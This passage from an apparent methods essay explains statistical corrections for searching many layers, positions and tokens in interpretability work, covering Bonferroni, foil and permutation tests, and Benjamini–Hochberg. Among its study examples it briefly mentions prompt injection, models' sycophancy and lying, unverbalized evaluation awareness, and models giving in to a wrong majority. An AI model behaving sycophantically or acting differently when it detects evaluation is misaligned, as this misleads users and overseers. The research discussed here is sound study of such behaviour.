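A defender of wide searches can reply that a lens is a tool for generating hypotheses. Anthropic invited a review of Gurnee and colleagues' paper, and the reviewer, who had replicated several of the results on Qwen3.6-27B, takes this view. In one of the paper's case studies, the lens output suggested that a model had taken some text for a prompt injection (instructions an outsider plants in the model's input). The reviewer says he would not have thought of this on a first reading. He suggests collecting the top ten tokens from every layer and position and having a language model search them for leads.

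A search of thousands of cells is reasonable for that purpose, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it, while a narrow search might miss the right explanation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a recovery rate, a first layer or a comparison between two models, because readers take those as findings. Confirming an explanation also requires new prompts or an intervention such as a swap, since the hit that suggested it can't be used to confirm it.

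Knowing the chance rate helps even in exploration. Suppose a lens flags 40 of 200 transcripts because a word such as "fake" reaches the top ten somewhere. If unrelated words of the same kind flag 36 of them, following up all 40 will mostly waste time. If they flag two, most of the 40 are worth reading.

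## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A researcher can calculate how much a search improves the best result by chance, or run the same search on words that should turn up nothing and see how well they rank. Calculation is quicker, but it relies on assumptions about layers and words that don't hold in real models. Both methods produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the model represents nothing about the target.

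### Adjusting for the number of looks

The oldest corrections need only the number of opportunities, M:

1. Compute a p-value at each opportunity.
2. Take the smallest one, p_min.
3. Replace it with M × p_min (Bonferroni) or 1 − (1 − p_min)^M (Šidák).

If the smallest p-value over 32 layers is 0.0005, the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections both give 0.016, which is still significant at the 5 percent level. If it is 0.003, they give 0.096 and 0.092, and the result is no longer significant.

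Bonferroni's correction follows from Boole's inequality, so it is safe whatever the correlation between layers. Šidák's correction is the earlier formula for the best of M independent ranks, with p_min in place of k/V. It is exact when the opportunities are independent and too strict when they tend to succeed together. If the 32 layers are equivalent to only nine independent opportunities, the corrected p-value should be 0.0045, but Šidák's correction gives 0.016, more than three times as large.

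In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) report figures that show the size of this overlap in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. They trained probes to find the binding sites at each of 48 layers, then repeated the training 100 times with shuffled labels. Depending on the group of proteins, 68 to 71 percent of the shuffled runs beat the 5 percent threshold of at least one layer. If the layers were independent, 91 percent would have. At that threshold, the 48 layers were therefore equivalent to about 23 independent ones.

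Long searches make these corrections demanding. With 4,800 opportunities, Bonferroni requires a p-value of about 0.00001 or lower at a single opportunity. If ranks were uniform over a vocabulary of 150,000, only rank 1 would qualify.

The bigger weakness is in step 1. Topical words rank better than the uniform formula implies, so a valid p-value at each layer has to come from foils. A researcher who has foils can run them through the whole search directly.

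### Testing one target against foils

The foil test works on a single item:

1. Choose N foils before looking at any ranks.
2. Find the target's best rank over the search set.
3. Find each foil's best rank over the same layers and positions, with the same kinds of variants.
4. Count the foils that do at least as well as the target, and call this number b.
5. Compute p = (1 + b) / (N + 1).

In the Sagrada Familia example, the target's best rank was 7. If 3 of 99 other countries reach rank 7 or better in the same search, p is 4/100 = 0.04. If 20 do, p is 0.21. The researcher doesn't need to know the effective number of opportunities, because overlap between layers affects the other countries' best ranks as much as the target's.

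The 1 in the formula is there because the target is one of the N + 1 words being compared. If it is no different from the foils, it is equally likely to take any rank. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/N instead produces too many false positives. With 20 random comparisons and a 5 percent threshold, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. The error gets worse with many tests. In the paper's example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each gives about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero, even though no gene has an effect. Bonferroni can't remove them, because it multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and zero stays zero. In the same way, 200 items with 20 foils each would produce about ten p-values of zero by chance.

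With twenty foils, the correct formula can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048, however well the target ranks. If 200 items are tested separately with Bonferroni's correction, each item needs a p-value of 0.00025 or lower and therefore at least 3,999 foils, which is impossible if the foils are countries.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used enough random baselines to correct for its eight tests. It compared the damage from deleting chosen directions in a model's activations with the damage from deleting random ones. With 500 random baselines, the smallest possible p-value was 0.002. The study corrected for the eight tests with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on, so the smallest possible corrected value was 0.016. With 100 baselines it would have been 0.079, and no effect, however large, could have been significant.

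Results with the smallest possible p-value can't be ranked either. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), one test with 200 shuffles gave all five representations the same p-value of 1/201. Each result is convincing by itself, but the p-values don't show which is strongest.

The foil test depends on exchangeability. If the model represents nothing about the target, swapping the target with any foil must leave the joint distribution of their best ranks unchanged. This allows the foils to be correlated with each other, but they should be about as common as the target, have as many variants, fit the topic as well, and be as likely to appear in the prompt. Obscure countries make poor foils for Spain because they would rarely rank high in any search, which makes Spain's rank look more impressive than it is. If the model represents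 Portugal as a possible answer, Portugal will rank high for that reason rather than by chance, and the test will be too strict.

### Shuffling the targets across items

Most studies make a claim about a whole set of items. A permutation test gives one p-value for that claim by using each item's target as a foil for the other items:

1. Choose a summary, such as the number of items whose target reaches the top 100 anywhere in the search set.
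2. Compute it for the real pairing of items and targets.
3. Reassign the targets among the items at random, keeping each target's list of variants.
4. Redo the whole search with the new pairing and compute the summary again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 m times and count the b shuffles that do at least as well as the real pairing. The p-value is (1 + b) / (m + 1).

Here is an invented example with four questions. Each cell gives the best rank of a country over all layers and variants:

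| Bridge entity of the question | Spain | Japan | Peru | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 7 | 900 | 4,100 | 2,300 |
| Japan | 1,200 | 15 | 6,000 | 700 |
| Peru | 60 | 2,500 | 88 | 5,200 |
| Egypt | 3,000 | 80 | 9,000 | 2,100 |

The real pairing, on the diagonal, gives three hits. There are 24 ways to assign the four countries to the four questions, and they average 1.25 hits. One other assignment also gives three, because Japan reaches the top 100 on the Egypt question too. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. Four items are too few to provide much evidence, even with three hits.

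With more items, there are too many assignments to list, so researchers sample them at random. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (1 + b) / (m + 1) is exact when the sampled shuffles are all distinct in the relevant sense and none repeats the original. Phipson and Smyth show that the formula is slightly too strict when repeats can occur.

Shuffling doesn't change the activations, so it preserves the correlations between layers and positions. It also preserves how common each word is and how many positions each prompt has. The researcher doesn't have to describe any of this, which is a large advantage over formulas.

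For a lens, the test takes very little compute. A study with 200 items and 200 targets needs one table of 40,000 best ranks, and each shuffle reads 200 cells of it. Probes can take much more because the researcher has to retrain them for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw a benchmark during training, uses a linear probe whose predictions can be recomputed for new labels with one matrix multiplication. It estimates that 1,000 shuffles at 24 layers take seconds on a laptop with this shortcut, which logistic probes don't allow.

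Statisticians call the general method the Westfall–Young procedure. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that no other single-step method with the same protection against even one false positive can detect more real effects when there are very many tests, few of the effects are real, and correlations are confined to blocks. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) explains the method for brain scans, where researchers test thousands of locations at once.

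### What to shuffle, and what to include in the search

The shuffle must preserve the structure of the data. Country questions should receive other countries, because a colour would be too easy to outrank. If Spain is the bridge entity in five questions, all five should receive the same new country, since they may succeed or fail together. Similarly, *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* notes that if successive brain scans of one person are correlated, researchers can't shuffle them freely and should treat only whole subjects as exchangeable.

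The shuffled analysis must also include every choice the researcher made after seeing results. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) scored 192 attention heads on how strongly they copy words in English text. Four heads that mattered for tasks such as copying bit strings all ranked in the top 38. If the scores were unrelated to those tasks, the probability of this would be 0.0013. But 38 was only one possible cutoff, and word copying was one of three possible scores. Repeating the choice of score and cutoff within each of 10,000 shuffles raised that probability to 0.0133.

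Even a p-value of 0.0133 may be too low. A fifth head met the rule for mattering on these tasks but ranked only 114th on word copying. Counting it as a failure raises the original p-value from 0.0013 to 0.006, before correcting for the choice of score and cutoff. Also, three of the four successful heads are in the same layer. If that layer has many heads that score high on both measures, shuffling scores across all six layers makes the result look less likely to occur by chance than it is.

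*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) dealt with this second problem when comparing the heads most important for sycophancy with those most important for lying. It shuffled heads only within their own layer, so each layer kept the same number of important heads in every shuffle. The overlap between the two sets remained significant at p < 0.0001 in all eight models tested.

### A null for the best layer

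A probe that beats shuffled labels at its best layer may still have benefited from a search over layers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests with an unkind or otherwise questionable premise to Llama 3.3 70B, which responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question. He trained a probe to predict these cases from the activations just before the response, using every fourth layer from 0 to 76, and repeated the training 200 times with shuffled labels at each of these 20 layers. Every tested layer from 4 onwards beat its own null distribution. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy beat all 200 shuffled runs, so p was about 0.005. The highest accuracy was 86.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

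That p-value is right for a layer named in advance. The highest of 20 accuracies needs a comparison with the highest of 20 shuffled accuracies:

1. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at all 20 layers.
2. Train and score the probe at every layer.
3. Record only the highest accuracy.
4. Repeat this 200 times and compare the real maximum with the 200 shuffled maxima.

Step 3 records the maximum because, with any smaller value, another location could score higher by chance and the null distribution would not account for it (Brainder, *Why the maximum statistic?*, 2017).

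For Jalal-Kamali's probe, the correction would almost certainly not change the result. An accuracy of 86.6 percent on 100 items is about seven standard errors above chance, and neighbouring layers did almost as well. But Bonferroni would raise his p-value from 1/201, the smallest that 200 shuffles can produce at any one layer, to 20/201, or 0.10. The maximum test has the same floor but doesn't multiply it by 20. For a weaker probe, the difference between the two nulls could decide the result, since about 70 percent of the shuffled runs on Boltz-1 beat the threshold of at least one layer.

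Each shuffle should also repeat the study's steps in the same order. If a study takes the best rank within each item and then averages over items, its shuffles need to do the same. A null that averages over items first and then picks the best layer would be too easy to beat.

Some researchers guard against chance results at single layers by requiring several good layers in a row. This works only if they allow for the correlation between neighbouring layers. If layers were independent, three successive results above the 5 percent threshold would occur somewhere among 48 layers about 0.5 percent of the time. On Boltz-1, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found runs of three in 12 to 17 percent of analyses with shuffled labels. Runs of five occurred in 4 to 7 percent, close to the intended 5 percent. These rates reflect the correlation between layers because each analysis used the same shuffled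 labels at every layer.

Both rules were also tested on artificial data with 65 stages and a weak signal that began at stage 20. When the correlation between neighbouring stages was 0.9, the three-in-a-row rule put the start at stage 1, while the five-in-a-row rule put it at stage 20. But a five-in-a-row rule applied to layers misses an intermediate step that is readable at only four layers.

### Claims about particular layers

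A best-layer test supports the claim that there is a signal somewhere. Researchers often want to say at which layers it appears. They could use Bonferroni or Holm to limit the chance of even one false layer, but if they can accept a few mistakes in a long list, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds more:

1. Sort the M p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i / M.
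3. Find the largest i that passes, and accept that layer and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose eight layers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The fifth passes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure because 0.030 is below 0.05 × 5/8 = 0.031, so the procedure accepts that layer and the four with smaller p-values. Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first two.

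The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Neighbouring layers often make the same mistake, so false findings may appear in several adjacent layers at once.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to identify the layers where an effect appears. They asked models to list animals and followed the J-lens scores of the animals' names. Just before the model wrote a name, that name's score was lower if the model was switching to a new category, such as from sea animals to pets. They tested this difference at every second layer and marked the layers where it was significant after the correction. In most models the difference appeared from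 the early-middle layers and grew until the late ones. The procedure suits this claim because it is about a range of layers rather than the best one.

Jalal-Kamali used the same procedure for 330 comparisons between the behaviour of different models, and 124 passed. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, about six of those could be false positives. The correction did not cover his search over probe layers, which was a separate set of tests.

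### From a hit rate to a detection rate

A p-value doesn't tell readers on how many items the lens found something. For that, they need to remove the chance hits from the hit rate. Let H be the observed hit rate and c the rate for foils in the same search. Let d be the share of items on which the target reaches the top k because the model represents it. The remaining 1 − d of items can still produce hits by chance, so

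H = d + (1 − d)c

Solving for d gives the corrected hit rate:

d = (H − c) / (1 − c)

If the foil has a 3 percent chance of a hit at each of eight independent layers, its chance of at least one hit is c = 0.216. If the target has a hit on 40 percent of items, the corrected rate is d = (0.40 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216) = 0.235. More than 40 percent of the target's hits are therefore probably due to chance.

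The formula assumes that chance hits are as common on items where the model represents the target as on other items. If chance hits never occurred on items with real detections, d would be H − c, or 0.184. If they occurred only on those items, they would add nothing to the hit rate, and d would be 0.40. The true value could be anywhere between these limits. Ni and Zou report H − c averaged over a band of layers, which is the cautious end of the range when the control is a fair comparison.

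The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 200 items and one foil per item, the standard error of H is 3.5 percentage points and that of d is about 5, if target and foil hits are independent. When c is high, the estimate is almost useless. For example, if H = 0.92 and c = 0.90, d is 0.20 with a standard error of at least 19 points. A stricter threshold or a shorter search would help more than the formula. Researchers should report negative values of d unchanged, because replacing them with zero would push up the average over several studies.

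### What a control task measures

Control tasks for probes address memorisation rather than search. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

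A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

Lenses use no labels, so they cannot memorise them. A selective probe can still benefit from a search over layers, and Hewitt and Liang's results show that the best layer can depend on the measure. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

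### Does correction hide real signals?

Researchers who use the best rank can fairly object that a correction strict enough to remove lucky hits will also remove some real ones. How many real hits it removes depends heavily on how they combine the layers.

Besides taking the smallest p-value, a researcher can average the layers or combine their p-values. To average them, one converts each p-value to a z-score, its distance from the mean of a standard normal distribution. Fisher's method adds up logarithms:

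X = −2 Σ ln p_i

If the M layers are independent and contain no signal, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2M degrees of freedom. The Cauchy method uses a function that grows very quickly as a p-value approaches zero:

T = (1/M) Σ tan((0.5 − p_i)π), with combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The next table shows these methods applied to two invented results over 32 independent layers. In one, a single layer has a p-value of 0.0005. In the other, eight layers each have a p-value of 0.02. In both, the remaining layers contain only noise, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

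| Method | One layer at 0.0005 | Eight layers at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value with Šidák | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| Cauchy | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| Fisher | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Mean over all 32 layers | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Mean over the right eight layers | 0.12 | below 0.0001 |

The strong signal at one layer remains significant after Šidák's correction, but averaging over layers weakens it. Even averaging over eight layers that include the right one gives a p-value of 0.12. For the weak signal at eight layers, taking the smallest p-value discards most of the evidence, while Fisher's method and the mean use it. The Cauchy method performs much like the smallest p-value when one layer dominates, and somewhat better when several layers show the signal.

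Detection rates over many repetitions show the same pattern. They assume independent layers and a 5 percent chance of a false positive:

| Test | 3.5 standard errors at one layer | 1.5 standard errors at eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| One signal layer, named in advance | 97% | 44% |
| Best of 32 layers with Šidák | 72% | 48% |
| Mean over all 32 layers | 15% | 68% |
| Mean over the right eight layers | 34% | over 99% |

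Not knowing the layer reduces the detection rate for the strong signal from 97 to 72 percent. Part of this loss comes from treating the layers as independent. If the 32 layers were equivalent to nine independent ones, a permutation test would detect the signal more than 80 percent of the time. Choosing the wrong summary reduces detection much more, since the mean over all layers detects the same signal only 15 percent of the time.

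Correlation is a bigger problem for Fisher's method and the mean. If the eight layers at 0.02 were copies of each other, they would amount to a single result at 0.02, but Fisher's formula would count them eight times and give 0.0003. The Cauchy method tolerates correlation fairly well when the combined p-value is small. A permutation test works for any of these summaries, because the shuffled data contain the same correlations. The researcher computes X, or the mean, for every shuffle and uses those values instead of the formula for its distribution.

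A band mean suits a signal that lasts for many layers. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studies whether probes for correct answers detect correctness or only the model's belief that its answer is correct. It averages results over the layers between 40 and 80 percent of the network's depth, which avoids selecting a peak for each model. The full layer-by-layer curves show the main difference developing across the middle and late layers, so a wide band is reasonable. The same average would be a poor choice for an intermediate step that appears at two layers and then fades.

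Researchers can also avoid the correction by testing a single number fixed in advance, as *Excess Separability* does, or by choosing the layer using separate items. Both approaches can miss a signal at an unexpected depth.

The best result needs no correction when the search works against the researcher's own claim. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, wanted to show that a partly trained model's activations contain information that its unembedding matrix can't yet express. They decoded the same activations with the unembedding matrices from other stages of training and reported the best accuracy any of them reached. They describe this as an upper bound because they chose the best matrix after scoring. A matrix that scored well by luck would make their claim harder to support, so the best matrix's failure to match a trained probe is more convincing.

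Choosing a summary can also become a search. Someone who tries the minimum, the mean, Fisher and Cauchy and reports the smallest of the four p-values has had four chances to get a small one. They can correct for this by also taking the smallest of the four in every shuffle, but it is simpler to choose the summary beforehand, based on how many layers the signal should occupy.

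## How can every condition be given the same search?

Researchers who plan a comparison in advance can often make the searches equal, which leaves less to correct afterwards. To do this, they must give the target and whatever they compare it with the same kinds of choices, the same number of options and the same selection procedure.

Two conditions can have identical settings and still get different searches. Suppose someone reads the target at ten layers, picks the layer where it ranks best, and then looks up a foil at that layer. They report both words at the same layer, but they chose that layer from ten using only the target's ranks.

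*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compared two models using settings chosen to suit only one of them. The study used an activation oracle and a base model to predict whether the trained model would mark a prompt as an evaluation. Both got the same question about activations from layer 48, a combination chosen because it gave the oracle its highest median AUROC on the same four benchmarks. The oracle scored 0.632 and the base model 0.362, where 0.5 is chance. Reversing the base model's predictions would raise its score to 0.638. If each model had used its own best question, layer and direction of prediction, the oracle might have had no advantage.

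### Foils, lenses, models and prompts

When researchers compare a target with foils, the usual problem is that one has more accepted forms than the other, such as six variants against two. Researchers can also create an imbalance by editing the foils after seeing the ranks. If one of 20 foils ranks better than the target, p is 2/21, or 0.095. If the researcher then decides that this foil was a poor choice and drops it, p falls to 1/20, or 0.05. Researchers therefore need to set any rule for excluding foils before they see the ranks.

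When comparing two lenses, a researcher should search the same number of layers for each but choose the layers separately, because a band of layers where one lens works well may be the wrong place to read the other. They can use development items to find each lens's best band of a given width, then score both lenses on test items. If the claim is about particular layers, such as "the J-lens reads this word earlier", the researcher should compare the lenses at every layer and show both curves.

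Models differ in depth and vocabulary size. Acharya and colleagues dealt with depth by reading twelve evenly spaced layers in every model. Vocabulary size is harder to adjust for. A top-100 rule is stricter in a larger vocabulary, so a model with 262,144 tokens would need k = 204 to cover the same share of its vocabulary as k = 100 covers in a model with 128,256. This equalises the chance rate for the average token, but perhaps not for the words in the study. If most of the extra tokens are pieces of code or words in other scripts, they may hardly ever outrank "Norway" in an English prompt. "Norway" would then have about the same rank in both models, and k = 204 would be too lenient. Running the same foils through both models shows which threshold is fairer.

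Prompts differ mainly in length. The easiest solution is to read positions with the same role in every prompt, such as the last token or the last token of the subject. If the researcher has no such position to use, they can draw ten positions at random from a 40-token prompt, compare them with all the positions of a ten-token prompt, and average over many draws. This is fair but wasteful, because about three quarters of the draws will miss a word that shows up at only one of the 40 positions.

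Researchers can also compare only items of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested ways to predict which answers from reasoning models are wrong. The number of tokens alone predicted this with an AUROC of 0.686, since wrong answers tend to be longer. They then divided the responses into ten groups by length and averaged the AUROC across the groups. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, close to chance. A lens study could group prompts in the same way, so that items within a group have roughly the same number of positions to search.

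### Why equal counts are not enough

Two conditions can offer the same number of opportunities and still have different chance hit rates, because some lenses and prompts favour certain words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) read a language model's activations at small patches of six dog pictures and six cat pictures, and checked whether "dog" or "cat" scored higher. Under the logit lens, "dog" scored higher than "cat" even on the cat patches until about layer 45. Someone who tested only dog pictures would have concluded that the logit lens could identify dogs at layers where "dog" scored higher for both animals.

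The study therefore subtracts the share of cat patches on which "dog" wins from the share of dog patches on which it wins. By that measure, the J-lens distinguished the animals from the first layer, while the logit lens was weak and unstable until about layer 50. Twelve pictures are a small sample, and the study found no comparable early signal in another group of models. But a chance rate measured with one lens can clearly be wrong for another.

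The same is true of prompts. In the invented example below, the target is always a country and every item offers 320 opportunities. Unlike the cooking questions, the geography questions mention other countries.

| | Geography questions | Cooking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per item | 320 | 320 |
| Items where the target has a hit | 46% | 30% |
| Items where a foil has a hit | 30% | 8% |
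| Corrected hit rate | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Targets have hits 16 points more often on the geography questions, but foils also have so many hits there that the corrected rates are almost equal. Correcting both kinds of question with the average foil rate of 19 percent would have given the geography questions a much higher corrected rate. Each condition therefore needs its own foils, even when the counts match.

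### A worked case: silent dissent

Ni and Zou asked whether a model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the fact behind its original answer. Their design follows the equal-search rule in most respects. For each item, the procedure was:

1. The model completes a two-step statement alone, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is.
2. Three scripted agents all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The answer comes from another true fact with a different bridge entity, in this case Italy.
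3. A moderator asks the model to complete the statement again.
4. Ni and Zou read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer, and look up the original bridge (Spain) and a control bridge.

The statements come from a collection of 45,595, filtered to those where the model got each step and the whole statement right. Depending on the model, 3 to 9 percent passed this filter. The original bridge appears nowhere in the conversation, except in some university names that contain the name of their city.

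For each item, the control is a randomly chosen bridge from another fact the model knows. It belongs to the same category as the original bridge, so if the original is a city, the control is too. Like the original, the control appears nowhere in the conversation. The control and its answer also differ from the bridges and answers of the item and the scripted agents.

Ni and Zou look up both entities in the same way. For each entity, they take the best rank among the first tokens of its words, excluding very short words, generic words such as "University", and tokens shared with another entity in the item. If an entity has no tokens left, they drop the item from any result that needs that entity. The score is the original bridge's hit@100 minus the control's, averaged over a band of layers.

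They chose the bands on development items, which contained 30 percent of the bridges. No bridge appears in both the development and test sets. For each model, they wrote the band, the prompt format, the categories and the hypotheses into a file and committed it before running any tests on that model. These are the results for models that gave in:

| Model | Band | Gave in | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
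| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17–23 of 32 | 90% | 0.03 | below 0.01 |

In the first three models, the J-lens often found the original bridge in the top 100 when the control was absent, even though the model was about to give the majority's answer. Neither the category nor the length of the search can easily explain this.

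The original bridge has an advantage over the control because the model's first answer, Madrid, is still in the conversation and could bring up Spain by association. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with that answer hidden. The J-lens scores were 0.43, 0.29 and 0.37 for the first three models and 0.25 for Llama. So the models can work out the bridge from the question alone, and Llama's 0.03 doesn't show that it had dropped the fact.

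A low score is also hard to interpret because a model that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give regardless of what they believed, the score for the original bridge fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for the others.

### What the design still leaves open

Ni and Zou raised k from 10 to 100 for the bridge, the control and both lenses, so none of them gets a longer search than the others. But the results depend on k. At k = 10, the J-lens score is 0.00 for every model except Qwen3.5-4B. At k = 500, the J-lens's lead over the logit lens on Gemma shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07.

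They also compared the ranks directly, without a threshold. Under the J-lens, the original bridge ranked better than the control in all four models, by factors of about 3 to 25. The difference between the lenses remained for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed for Gemma. The evidence that the models still represent the bridge is therefore stronger than the evidence that the J-lens reads it better.

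Ni and Zou also changed the rule for choosing bands. The first version excluded the last layer and kept any other layer where the J-lens scored at least 0.5 when the model correctly answered alone. On Qwen3.6-27B this selected only layer 62 of 64, where the J-lens and the logit lens did equally well on development data. They then wrote a second version, which they used for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama. It kept layers where the J-lens scored at least 0.3 and beat the logit lens by at least 0.25 when the scripted agents agreed with the model.

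The second version favours the J-lens by design. In the band it selected for Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens scored 0.22 on the test and the logit lens 0.00. At layer 62, the J-lens scored 0.73 and the logit lens about 0.67. If each lens had been tested on its own best layers, both sets would probably have included some near the output, and the scores would have been nearly tied. Ni and Zou acknowledge that, for these two models, the test shows only whether a known advantage persists when the model gives in. It supports a claim about intermediate layers, but not the claim that the J-lens is better overall.

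Gemma is a fairer test because its band comes from the first version, which does not use the logit lens. The two lenses also read the bridge almost equally well when the model answered alone (0.82 and 0.78). After the model gave in, the J-lens led by 0.19, although Ni and Zou had predicted no difference.

The control may also have a different number of words from the original bridge. "Spain" gives one token to look up, while "United Arab Emirates" gives three and so has more chances of a hit. Because the controls are drawn at random from the same categories, these differences should roughly cancel over a large test set. They may not cancel among the items where a model gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on only 54 items, with 18 different bridges.

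Removing shared tokens probably works against the study's claim, since a bridge is more likely to share a word with its own answer than a control is. It also changes which items remain. In one university category of the full collection, 23 percent of the bridges lose all their words and drop out. Drawing controls with the same number of remaining tokens would fix the difference in length but not the loss of items.

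A smaller imbalance appears in an exploratory experiment by Ni and Zou. They added the J-lens direction of the original bridge to the activations to see if the model would return to its first answer. At the best strength, it did so in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they added the control's direction. They picked that strength after seeing the results, and they note that the two confidence intervals meet for the larger model. They could make the search equal by also reporting the control at its own best strength.

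### Where random controls come from

A randomly drawn control depends on the pool it comes from and on which items happen to be drawn. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured both effects in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, by how much attention each head pays to the relevant part of an image. They did this in twelve slightly different ways and took the top 100 heads each time.

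In the steering test, they forced these heads to attend to one part of the image. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the right part, minus its probability when the heads attend to a wrong part. For comparison, they steered 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set, and 20 sets drawn from any layer.

The pool from which random heads are drawn can change whether the chosen heads look better or worse than chance. One of the twelve sets scored 0.102, slightly better than the 0.084 average for random sets matched by layer but much worse than the 0.331 average for random sets from any layer. Kadir and Sonntag also tried random heads that matched the chosen ones in both layer and attention to images. Four of the twelve sets beat all 20 of these controls, although none of the twelve had done significantly better than the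 controls matched by layer alone.

Chance mattered even more, with single random sets matched by layer scoring anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads each used one random set as their baseline. With a spread this wide, a single draw could make almost any set of heads look useful or useless.

A second test gave a much clearer result. Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much this hurt the model's answers. Two of the chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while the 250 random sets drawn for each averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. A single random set would have led to the right conclusion here, although correcting for twelve tests still required more than 20. A researcher also has to draw several random sets to know how much they vary.

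For a lens, matching by layer means reading the foils at the same layers as the target, and matching by attention is like choosing equally common foils. The steering results also depend on how strongly the heads are forced. In a small pilot at a weaker strength, some of the chosen sets did seem to differ from random ones.

### One draw, five draws and 200,000

Even a random baseline drawn from the right pool can get too short a search. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged a model to see if it would make the same errors as people with aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. They compared it with 278 patients on a 175-picture naming test.

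In one study, researchers added random noise to one of a model's 40 layers, with ten noise levels and ten proportions of affected units. This gave 4,000 conditions, which they repeated with 50 random seeds. They sorted the responses into seven types, such as correct answers, related words and invented words. They counted a patient as matched if the model's numbers were within normal retest variation of the patient's for at least six of the seven types.

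| Conditions tried for each patient | Patients matched |
|---|---|
| 1, drawn at random | 13.42% |
| 5, drawn at random | 34.86% |
| 4,000, all with one seed (average over seeds) | 90.9% |
| 200,000, all with every seed | 97.8% |

Yang and colleagues test their headline figure of 97.8 percent against the one-draw baseline and get a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸. For the effect size they use the five-draw baseline, which their supplement describes as matched in effort to the search. But the search tried 200,000 conditions, so it had far more chances than either baseline. Every row of the table uses the same damaged model, so the table shows how much the number of draws alone can raise the rate.

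If all patients were equally easy to match, five draws would have matched 51 percent of them. The actual figure is lower because some patients match many conditions and others match very few. Five draws therefore matched only about as many patients as three would have if all were equally easy to match.

Yang and colleagues make one comparison with an equal search. They drew five conditions from the damaged model and five artificial error profiles with similar overall numbers of each error type. The model's conditions matched 34.86 percent of patients on six of the seven error types, and the artificial profiles matched 25.82 percent, a ratio of 1.35. On five of the seven types, the rates were almost the same, at 62.65 percent for the model and 63.38 percent for the artificial profiles. They explain that unequal numbers of draws would have mixed up the model's advantage with that of a longer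 search.

The ratio is much better evidence than the contrast between 97.8 and 13.42 percent, and it is far more modest. Its meaning is a little uncertain because the main text says the artificial profiles break the correlations between error types, while the supplement says they preserve them. The ratio might also change if each side had 200,000 draws.

Yang and colleagues also kept each patient's best condition but took the median result over the 50 seeds instead of the best one, which reduced the matched share to 55.8 percent. This is still somewhat favourable, since they chose the condition from 4,000 using the same seeds. They could remove that advantage by choosing the condition on 25 seeds and scoring it on the other 25.

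The narrower claim that almost every patient resembles some setting of the damaged model could still be true. But to show that the resemblance is specific to aphasia, the researchers would need to run the full search on error profiles that the model should not be able to match.

### Reading at a fixed depth

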